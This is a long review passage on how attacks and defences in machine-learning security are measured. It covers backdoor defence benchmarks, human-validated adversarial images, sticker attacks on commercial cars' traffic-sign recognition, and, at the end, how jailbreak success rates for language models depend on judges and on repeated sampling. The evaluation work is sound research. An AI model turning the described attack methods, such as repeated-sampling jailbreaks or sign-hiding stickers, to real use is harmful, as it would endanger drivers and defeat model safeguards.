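Training normally ends with a falling learning rate, so that the network makes smaller and smaller adjustments. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), the settings schedule the first reduction at pass 100 of a 100-pass run, so the learning rate never falls and the backdoored networks are less accurate than they should be. Defences that fine-tune these networks also complete their training, and the accuracy this adds looks like a benefit of the defence.

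To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues ran the same defences on a "twin", a network trained the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a backdoor. They then swapped the learning-rate schedules of two attacks. The accuracy drops below are averages over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method called NAD, each with eleven training runs. A negative drop means that accuracy rose.

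| Training recipe | Learning rate | Twin's clean accuracy | Clean accuracy cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (original) | 91.50% | −1.84 points |
| WaNet | Falls | 94.18% | 0.78 points |
| BadNets | Falls (original) | 93.71% | 0.50 points |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 points |

Whether accuracy falls or rises depends on the schedule, regardless of which attack's recipe the network used. The twin networks had no backdoor, so removing one can't explain their gains in accuracy.

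The faulty setting doesn't change the ranking of defences against a single attack, because they all start from the same network. It matters when a paper compares accuracy drops across attacks or says that a defence improves on the undefended network. For example, the paper on a defence called TSBD reports that average clean accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70% after repair. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on WaNet twins, it raised accuracy by 1.11 points with the original schedule and lowered it by 2.59 points with the corrected one. Without the two poorly trained attacks, the published average shows a loss in accuracy instead of a gain.

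The twin also shows how much accuracy a clean network loses when someone applies a defence to it as a precaution. On BadNets, SAU lowers accuracy by 1.39 points on the backdoored network and 2.70 on the twin, while fine-tuning lowers it by 1.01 and 0.13. If one network in ten has a backdoor, the expected drop is about 2.6 points for SAU and 0.2 for fine-tuning. ABL lowers the twin's accuracy by 33 points, so it is worth using only with good reason to suspect poisoning.

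The twin also starts about two points more accurate than the backdoored network, so the difference between the two accuracy drops does not measure the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues say they can't tell from their experiment how much of that difference the twin's higher starting accuracy explains.

The accuracy drop also depends on the amount of clean data used. Fine-pruning lowered the twin's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it, so readers can't compare a paper's accuracy drop with any other unless the paper reports this amount.

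### Losses hidden in single classes

Average accuracy, even when measured correctly, can stay high despite serious damage to one class. Song and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-100 network with D3, a method that pushes the network's weights away from their backdoored values. ASR fell to 0.05% and overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, a nearly perfect result by the usual measures. But accuracy on one class fell by about 25 points (24 to 26 over three repetitions).

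An average can hide such a loss in two ways. The first is dilution. If one of 100 equal classes loses 25 points and the rest stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 points. The second is compensation, where a gain of 25 points in another class brings the overall change back to zero. Song and colleagues therefore measure losses class by class:

class loss = max(0, class accuracy before repair − class accuracy after repair)

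worst-class loss = the largest class loss

tail loss = mean class loss over the worst-affected 20% of classes

The tail loss shows whether the damage goes beyond one class. In the D3 example it was 11.13 points, so the 20 worst-affected classes lost a total of about 223 points. The average over all 100 classes still rose by 0.72 points, so other classes must have gained at least 295 points in total. The repair greatly reduced accuracy in some classes and raised it in others, but the overall figure shows only the small net gain.

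ANP removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances, and I-BAU trains the network to resist the perturbations that most easily mislead it. The table gives more of their results.

| Dataset and attack | Repair | ASR after | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | Fine-tuning | 9.83% | +0.93 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | ANP | 5.07% | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
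| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | Fine-pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

Some worst-class loss would appear by chance because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a repair changes the result for ten images in every class, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or cause one, the worst-affected of the 100 classes will typically lose about 8 points. The 9.67-point loss for fine-pruning could be mostly noise, but the losses of 25 and 52 points are too large to be explained by chance. A paper that reports worst-class loss should also give the number of test images per class.

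In the 52-point case, the affected class was the attacker's target, class 0, in all three repetitions. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target was never the worst-affected class, so checking only the target class is not enough. Different repairs also tend to damage different classes. The median overlap between the most affected classes of two repairs was 0.22, measured as the number of classes on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of 20, this is about seven classes in common.

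For each repaired network, Song and colleagues studied the version with the highest overall accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%. These are the usual criteria, so the hidden losses occurred in networks that would normally be judged the best.

### Results on other datasets and networks

In *SoK*, which combines a literature survey with new experiments, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested whether defences keep working when the setting changes. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) with four network architectures and five attacks. They ran every defence with the default settings from its published code.

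The table gives results for CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and architectures. The first column of figures comes from training data that nobody had poisoned.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | ASR, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.2% | 87.9% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 62.2% | 22.0% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 61.8% | 20.5% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 53.3% | 17.9% |
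| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.2% | 47.5% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.8% | 17.4% |

AIBD has the lowest ASR, but its networks misclassify about 97% of clean images. BadExpert has the highest clean accuracy, although it hardly stops the attacks. NAD and PDB offer the best balance here, but both leave about a fifth of attacks successful.

These rankings don't carry over to ImageNet. Metasift, which was nearly useless on CIFAR-100, was the only defence on ImageNet that combined high clean accuracy (66% to 80%) with an ASR of 1% or less. NAD and I-BAU severely reduced clean accuracy there, and several other defences ran out of time or memory. Results on CIFAR-100 also depended on the network's architecture. Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but about 51% on a vision transformer.

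Results on CIFAR-100 also varied widely with the type of trigger. NAD and PDB lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 1% or less for some simple triggers while keeping 60% to 70% clean accuracy. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, the defences with the lowest ASR reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Simple attacks were not always easy to remove, however. One defence that filters training data left BadNets, the oldest attack in the study, with an ASR of 93.8%.

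Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets, using the average distance from the defence's mean ASR. If a defence leaves ASRs of 5%, 20% and 50% on three datasets, the mean is 25% and the average distance is 16.7 points. A low figure is meant to show consistency, but a defence also gets one if it ruins every network or never stops any attack. Of the three defences with the lowest figures, I-BAU and Trap and Replace reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to almost zero, and PDB failed completely on that dataset.

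The main reason for caution is that Abad and colleagues used default settings. They say they probably underestimated several defences, since a careful user would adjust the settings to the dataset. Their averages also leave out failed runs, so the averages for two defences in the same chart may cover different tests. The results are good evidence that a defence can't be moved to a new dataset without adjustment, but weaker evidence of how well each one could work after tuning.

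A single run can also give a misleading attack success rate (ASR), even when its clean accuracy is reliable. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them.

### Detection scores and the retrained network

Dey and Islam retrained a network on the data left after filtering, whereas defences that filter training data are often judged only by how well they find poisoned examples. In their dog-to-cat attack, 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels are wrong. Each of the three detectors below scored every image for suspicion, and for each detector, Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 most suspicious images before retraining. All three detectors used the same image features, which came from a public network that had not been trained on the labels.

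| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Clean accuracy after retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour check | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.51% | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.57% | 67.3% |
| Prototype check | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.04% | 25.7% |

The neighbour check counts how many similar images have a different label. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, uses predicted class probabilities. The prototype check compares each image with the average of every class. AUROC is the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen poisoned example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prototype check has the lowest AUROC of the three, yet it leaves the network with by far the lowest attack success. Confident Learning has a slightly higher AUROC, but attack success after using it is 2.6 times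 as high.

Detectors with the same AUROC can leave very different numbers of poisoned labels in the data, because AUROC covers the whole ranking while deletion removes only the 2,728 top-ranked images. If a detector ranks 5% of the clean images (2,425) above every poisoned one and the rest below, its AUROC is 0.95, but 2,425 of the deleted images are clean and 1,197 poisoned labels survive. Another detector could also reach an AUROC of 0.95 by ranking 90% of the poisoned images at the very top and scattering the rest at random, and then at most 150 poisoned labels would survive.

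AUPRC averages the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned as more examples are flagged, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The prototype check correctly scores far higher than the other methods on this measure, but Confident Learning and the neighbour check score almost equally even though their retrained networks differ by 14 points of ASR. Dey and Islam also report smaller reversals. For example, a variant of the prototype check had a lower AUPRC than the original but left an ASR of 23.0%, compared with the original's 25.7%. That difference could be chance, because the original's ASR had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three training runs.

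Deleting images can also lower the retrained network's clean accuracy. On the truck-to-deer attack, SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images, and the retrained network had an ASR of 0.97% and a clean accuracy of 90.94%. The prototype check deleted 2,981 images, and the retrained network had an ASR of 0.20% and a clean accuracy of 92.23%. On the dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE again deleted 10,000 images, but the ASR after retraining was still 51.3%. All of these results come from one dataset, one type of network and one trigger. The public network that supplied the features already recognises CIFAR-10 images very well, so the prototype check might do worse on medical scans or other unfamiliar images.

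An adaptive attacker can reverse the ranking of the detectors. When the attacker chose label changes to evade the prototype check, that check found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour check found 58.5%. The neighbour check was also harder to evade, as the attacker could find only 5 label changes that stayed below its threshold, compared with 579 for the prototype check.

However, finding more of the poisoned labels didn't always help. In another test against the attacker who targets the prototype check, Dey and Islam used each detector to delete 5% of the data. The neighbour check found 45.0% of the changed labels and the prototype check 28.4%, but the retrained networks had ASRs of 22.2% and 24.2% respectively. With three training runs, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

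## Checks against human judgement and deployed systems

The rates described so far compare a network's answers with labels that people gave the original images. If an attack changes what an image shows, an answer counted as an error may be right. Most of the tests also cover only the network, while a driver or patient depends on a whole system. Researchers have examined both problems using human raters, commercial cars and medical images.

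### Perturbations that change the true label

A perturbation budget should be small enough that the true label can't change. Carlini criticised DEEPSEC for breaking this rule with L∞ budgets as high as 0.6. When colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey. With 0.6, the attacker can set every colour value anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to replace a truck with a low-contrast picture of a cat. A network that classifies this image as a cat is right, but a tester who reuses the old label counts an error. Budgets this large can help to expose a failing attack, but they can't show which of two models is more robust.

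The opposite mistake occurs when a perturbation changes the true class but the network keeps its old answer, which the usual test counts as correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced such images from MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In one, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on the same new label.

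| Alteration | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0 (few pixels changed), by program | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ budget of 0.4. On the program's images at that budget, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the raters' labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, they matched the raters' labels 12% of the time. The certificate's proof is valid, but it guarantees that the network gives the same answer even when the altered image should get a different one.

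Robust networks agreed with people less often on these images than an ordinary network did. On the images with a budget of 0.4 that people relabelled, the ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defended network with a measured robust accuracy of 60% at the same budget, agreed 8% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a series of budgets and found that agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. Each percentage comes from fewer than 150 images, so the trend is better evidence than any single figure.

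Choosing a better budget can't fully solve the problem. Suppose a change of 0.3 can turn an image of a 3 into a 5, while brightening the whole image by 0.5 leaves it a 3. A network trained for a budget of 0.2 may still fail on the brighter image, and one trained for 0.5 has to ignore the change from 3 to 5. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure without this conflict is as hard as solving the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour rule using that measure would classify every image correctly.

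They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand such large perturbations. But they cite studies of colour photographs in which a change of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and one of 16/255 could make a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) sets its largest perturbation budgets at the size where an adversarially trained model's accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people, whichever comes first.

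### Human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is far smaller, but some labels appear to change even at that size. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that leads RobustBench with 73.71% robust accuracy. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, then labelled the 2,629 test images it misclassified under AutoAttack.

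The people labelled about 64% of the difficult images correctly on average. Assuming they would also have labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the difficult images correctly, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

Some of the human errors were not caused by the attack. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they also mislabelled roughly 11% to 15% of the clean versions. Those 300 to 400 images account for three to four of the 9.5 points by which human accuracy fell short of 100%.

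Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. Scoring the network by what raters saw in the attacked images would turn about 280 of its errors into correct answers and bring its accuracy to about 76.5%.

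Leaving out all the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction is one-sided, because the raters checked only the images counted as errors. A person might no longer give the original label to some of the 7,371 images counted as correct, and removing those would lower the score. The attack also produces different images for each network, so 79.49% can't be compared with other scores on the leaderboard.

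These results suggest that the highest robust accuracy worth seeking on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is between 90% and 93%. The lower figure is the estimated human accuracy, and the upper is the score of a network that correctly labels every image except the 727 invalid ones. To score much higher, a network would have to give labels that people no longer see in the images. The best network is still about 17 points below the human estimate, so it has many real errors left to correct.

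Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar limit in another way. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted formulas to the results, which predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited training data of perfect quality. Reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ calculations, up to a billion times as many as their best network needed. An extrapolation that long is uncertain, and so is the estimate of human accuracy, which came from only three people, all members of the research team. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so human accuracy might be even lower on perturbations designed to fool people.

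The invalid images also weaken Yang and colleagues' argument that CIFAR-10 classes are too far apart to overlap at the usual perturbation budgets. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between training images, but an attacker doesn't have to reproduce an existing photograph of a cat. The attacker only has to make a blurry image of a dog look more like a cat than a dog, which can take a much smaller change.

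### Agreement between robust models and people

A network can also have high robust accuracy and still classify unfamiliar images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this with four robust ImageNet models, whose accuracies under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair of models, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until the two models confidently labelled the image differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". The search produced 1,008 images from eight classes. Sixty people took part, with ten judging each image. They chose between the two models' labels and rated their confidence.

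Each model agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another model. Participants' choices matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when participants said they were certain, the models agreed with them only about 50% of the time.

The average agreement for each pair of models was bound to be 50%, because the two models always gave opposite answers and the participant had to choose one of them. No model did clearly better than the others, which is more informative. In a simulation, a model that matched human judgement scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images designed to make it disagree with another model, so a model like that would have stood out.

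Images made for other models better measure general agreement with people, because the average is not forced to 50%. On these images, the four models agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, and another 17 robust models, not used to make the images, averaged 67.3%. Two people judging the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. Among the 17 models, higher accuracy under PGD-100 was not significantly associated with closer agreement with people, but with so few models, a correlation would have had to be nearly 0.5 to be significant.

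These findings are compatible with the models' robust accuracies, which cover changes of up to 4/255 to real photographs, whereas the search could produce images far from any photograph. The study covers only models trained for that perturbation budget, with one trained copy of each. The models also differ in training data and method, so the results can't show why some agreed with people more than others.

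### Chest X-rays with several correct labels

For medical images, even the original label may be in doubt. One chest X-ray can show several diseases, and radiologists often disagree about them. In a 2023 workshop paper, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested classifiers that cover 18 diseases. Earlier studies had reported attack success rates at or near 100%, but mostly on simpler tasks such as telling healthy X-rays from diseased ones.

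Their main measure allows for several labels:

k-accuracy = labels that are in both the top k true labels and the top k predicted labels ÷ k

When k = 1, k-accuracy is ordinary accuracy. The table gives k-accuracy under a 25-step PGD attack at 1/255. The models are all DenseNet-121s, each trained on a different X-ray collection. The combined collection includes NIH, CheXpert and PadChest. Random guessing would score about 5.6% for k = 1 and 16.7% for k = 3.

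| Training collection | NIH images, k = 1 | NIH images, k = 3 | PadChest images, k = 1 | PadChest images, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 21.4% | 3.3% | 13.9% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% | 12.1% | 53.6% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 27.9% | 17.5% | 49.3% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 16.4% |
| Combined | 4.8% | 32.1% | 8.6% | 37.7% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 19.5% |

On NIH images, the NIH model is the most robust for k = 1, but the PadChest model is the most robust for k = 3. On PadChest images, the NIH model ranks second to last for k = 1 and last for k = 3. Which architecture does better also depends on the test images. Of two models trained on the combined collection, DenseNet-121 does better on NIH images (4.8% versus 3.3%) and ResNet-50 does better on PadChest images (11.4% versus 8.6%).

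Ghamizi and colleagues also proposed a measure of risk, because some wrong diagnoses do more harm than others. A model scores worse if an attack pushes its predictions towards diseases rarely seen together with the original one. By this measure, the NIH model was the most robust under all three versions of the attack. The RSNA model did best on two standard error measures, mean squared error and cross-entropy, although its k-accuracy under the same attack was 0% for both values of k.

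Some of these differences may come from a weak attack. Accuracy for k = 1 rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget increased, whereas a strong attack would have lowered it. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few. The measure for k = 3 is also a problem because an X-ray with one labelled disease has no second or third true label to compare. The study gives good reason not to rely on a single dataset or measure, but its rankings might change under a stronger attack.

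*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) examines whether an attack can defeat a classifier while leaving an image that could still be a real radiograph. A small L∞ budget doesn't guarantee that the image will look realistic.

### Traffic signs in commercial cars

Studies of attacks on traffic sign recognition usually report the share of video frames in which the attack fools a detector. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three published attacks also worked on commercial cars. All three were hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop the car from detecting a real sign. The four cars, from the 2023 and 2024 model years, are not identified but come from a list of five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

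Carmakers keep their networks secret, so Wang and colleagues designed the stickers using two public detectors. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only 25 mph signs and one could read both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. Testing each pairing with three attacks and two detectors made 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

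Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on other models. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. FTE, which had the highest published rate at 89.8%, never succeeded, while RP2, with a published rate of 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. None of the original code was public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. Their versions did about as well as the originals or better when tested on the original detectors.

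### Why frame-by-frame success misleads

The researchers then showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. Because such a car needs to detect a sign only once, an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, has to work only once, while a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach.

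Wang and colleagues turned this into two system-level measures. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign. If the attack succeeds in a share f₁ of the frames in the first stretch, f₂ in the next, and so on, then:

hiding success (SysHA) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

appearing success (SysAA) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

Suppose that a hiding attack and an appearing attack each fool the detector in half the frames, and that an approach has five stretches. The hiding attack has to work in all five, so it succeeds on 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of approaches. The appearing attack has to work in only one, so it succeeds on 96.9%, a gap of 93.8 points. The gap grows with more stretches. These rates are calculated, and nobody measured the gap on a car.

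The table shows the hiding formula's results for attacks on the detectors they were designed for. Wang and colleagues measured frames over the last 30 metres before a stop sign, and averaged SysHA over driving speeds of 25 to 35 mph and several memory times.

| Attack | Average share of frames | Share in the weakest 5 metres | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
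| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hides the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but it usually fails between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with memory would detect the sign. System-level measures can also reverse a ranking. The hiding version of SIB fools the detector in about three times as many frames as the appearing version, but its system-level success rate is only 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing version.

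Multiplying the shares assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. If a sticker worked for the whole approach on half the drives and failed throughout on the rest, the rate of hiding success would be 50% however many stretches there were. The car tests, where each combination worked every time or never, look closer to this case than to independence.

Memory doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed, either. All six attacks failed on the one car that didn't remember its sign, while both successful attacks were on a car that did. The low speed may also have made signs harder to hide than they would be on a road. A car that can detect a sign from 50 metres has it in view for about 22 seconds at 5 mph, but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, if a car needs one second to remember a sign, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames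 would hide it on about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph.

The test is also small. If an attack fails three times out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. But they counted every car sold by the five brands on the list, including the brand they didn't test, and assumed that all models of a brand use the same system, so the true share could be much lower.

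### Later tests of appearing attacks

The formulas predict that appearing attacks will do better against commercial cars, and the results of one later test fit this prediction. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that resemble logos or graffiti but are detected as traffic signs. The patterns succeeded 97% of the time against commercial systems from two car brands, with two types of sign. The test changed both the attack method and its goal, so the result doesn't show how much the cars' memory contributed. In a separate test of the effects on driving, the patterns always triggered unnecessary emergency stops, while older attacks never did.

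Ma and colleagues also found that 68% of participants took the patterns generated by an older method for real traffic signs. Some of those patterns still had the word "STOP" on them. If a car detects a stop sign there, the detection matches most people's judgement, so counting it as a successful attack overstates the detector's weakness.

Many researchers can't get access to several new cars and continue to test public models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) photographed attacked signs from various distances and angles and found success rates broadly similar to its earlier results. It printed the signs on A4 paper, making them much smaller than real ones, and tested recognition models rather than a car. Its results show that the attack still works after the signs are printed and photographed, but they don't predict whether a car that remembers signs would miss one on the road.

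## Surveys of reporting practice and the conditions for comparing two rates

Few readers can repeat these experiments, so most comparisons of attacks or defences rely on published rates. Whether a comparison is possible depends first on which rates the papers report.

### A count of 183 backdoor papers

Besides running their own experiments, Abad and colleagues surveyed how other researchers evaluate backdoor defences. They collected 181 papers from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. Of these, 48 came from four security conferences (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and 133 from five AI conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI). They added two papers from elsewhere, one on fine-pruning and one on a defence called STRIP, because many other papers use these methods for comparison. For each paper they recorded the datasets, networks, attacks and metrics, what the defender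 is assumed to know, and whether the tests included an adaptive attacker.

The table gives the approximate share of papers that report each item. The overall figures for ASR and clean accuracy are calculated from the numbers of papers.

| Item | AI venues | Security venues | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 65% | 80% | 69% |
| Clean accuracy | 48% | 39% | 46% |
| Adaptive attacker | 55% | 67% | 58% |

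At security venues, 80% of papers report an attack success rate (ASR) and only 39% report clean accuracy, so at least 41% report an ASR without clean accuracy. At AI venues, the minimum is 17%. Readers of those papers can't tell whether a defence stopped the attack by making the network much less accurate on clean inputs.

A missing rate isn't always a fault, however. Some defences only check whether a finished network has a backdoor. They leave the network unchanged, so its clean accuracy doesn't drop, and their papers report how often the check is right. A defence that filters inputs does reduce the share of clean inputs that get a correct answer, but its paper may report this as a false positive rate. If a filter rejects 5% of clean inputs at random and the network labels 93% correctly, users get a correct answer for about 88%. Abad and colleagues split their counts by venue, not by type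 of defence, so the counts don't show how many papers left out a rate they should have reported.

The 58% figure for adaptive attackers has a similar limit, because a token test counts the same as a serious one. It also contradicts the claim in the survey's introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers, though the figure is the better evidence. In the introduction, 73% is the share of defences tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in the conclusion it is the share tested only on those two. The second version can't be right, because the survey also found that most papers use three datasets.

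Other survey findings also affect whether two papers can be compared. None of the five most commonly tested attacks is newer than 2021, so a high score may show only that a defence stops old attacks. Many papers omit the ASR before the defence is applied, so readers can't tell how much the defence reduced it. Most don't discuss how the defence affects a network with no backdoor, and only about 5% report running time. About 80% provide source code, which should let others fill these gaps, but *AutoAdvExBench* showed that published code often doesn't run.

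The counts describe these nine conferences without sampling error, although the 2025 data are incomplete. They are weaker evidence about the whole field because they leave out journals and other conferences. If the papers are treated as a sample, the 15-point gap in ASR reporting between the two kinds of venue has a margin of error of about ±14 points. The gaps for clean accuracy and adaptive attackers are 9 and 12 points, with margins of about ±16, so they could be due to chance. The survey also can't show whether the reported rates are correct, because a paper may report everything and still have used a weak attack.

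For perturbations, Cinà and colleagues describe similar inconsistencies in the choice of models, metrics and computing limits. But they don't count papers, so their work doesn't show how common each problem is.

### What a success rate estimates

Two papers may also use the same name for different quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in tests of language models, where researchers use attack success rate (ASR) to compare jailbreaks or to rank models by safety. The paper compares an ASR to the survival rate in a medical trial. The survival rate describes the patients in the trial, but a doctor wants to know about future patients, so it matters to the doctor only as an estimate of some underlying rate.

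A comparison of two rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities would be worth comparing even if both were known exactly. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails this condition, however many patients take part. The second, measurement validity, is that each published rate is a good estimate of its underlying quantity.

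Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity for a jailbreak by what counts as success, which harmful requests an attacker might make, and what the attacker knows and may do. In an experiment, a judge (often another language model) decides what counts as success, and a fixed list of prompts represents the possible requests. Either the judge or the list can distort the rate.

Chu and colleagues' list of test prompts includes ten that are supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of these prompts would clearly break the rules, while seven prompts were borderline and two were harmless. Chu and colleagues reported an attack success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes may have been acceptable answers.

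The judge's mistakes change the expected rate as follows:

expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Suppose an attack actually succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. If its TPR is 76% and its FPR is 16% on the first model, the expected ASR is 46%. If its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 30% on the second, the expected ASR is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Testers who check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand can estimate TPR and FPR for each model and solve the equation for the true success rate.

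The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one jailbreak with two judges. It succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by fixed rules, but on 64% and 36%, respectively, when judged by ChatGPT.

### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts affects the underlying quantity itself. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

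1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that depends on this effect. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older one, GCG, on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, and was judged on one answer per prompt. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each prompt, it collected eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so we can't tell from the two rates which method is better.

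The formula applies to a single prompt, and applying it to an average over prompts can give a badly wrong result. Suppose the average chance of success per attempt is 5%. If every prompt has a 5% chance, 20 attempts succeed on 64% of prompts. If one prompt in 20 always works and the rest never do, 20 attempts succeed on only 5%. With the same average, the result can fall anywhere between these two.

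Chouldechova and colleagues saw this in their own experiment, which collected 49 answers to each of 100 prompts at each of the 49 settings. The average chance of success for a single answer stayed near 20% at nearly all settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers rose with the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. At higher temperatures, some prompts that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success, and many of them succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

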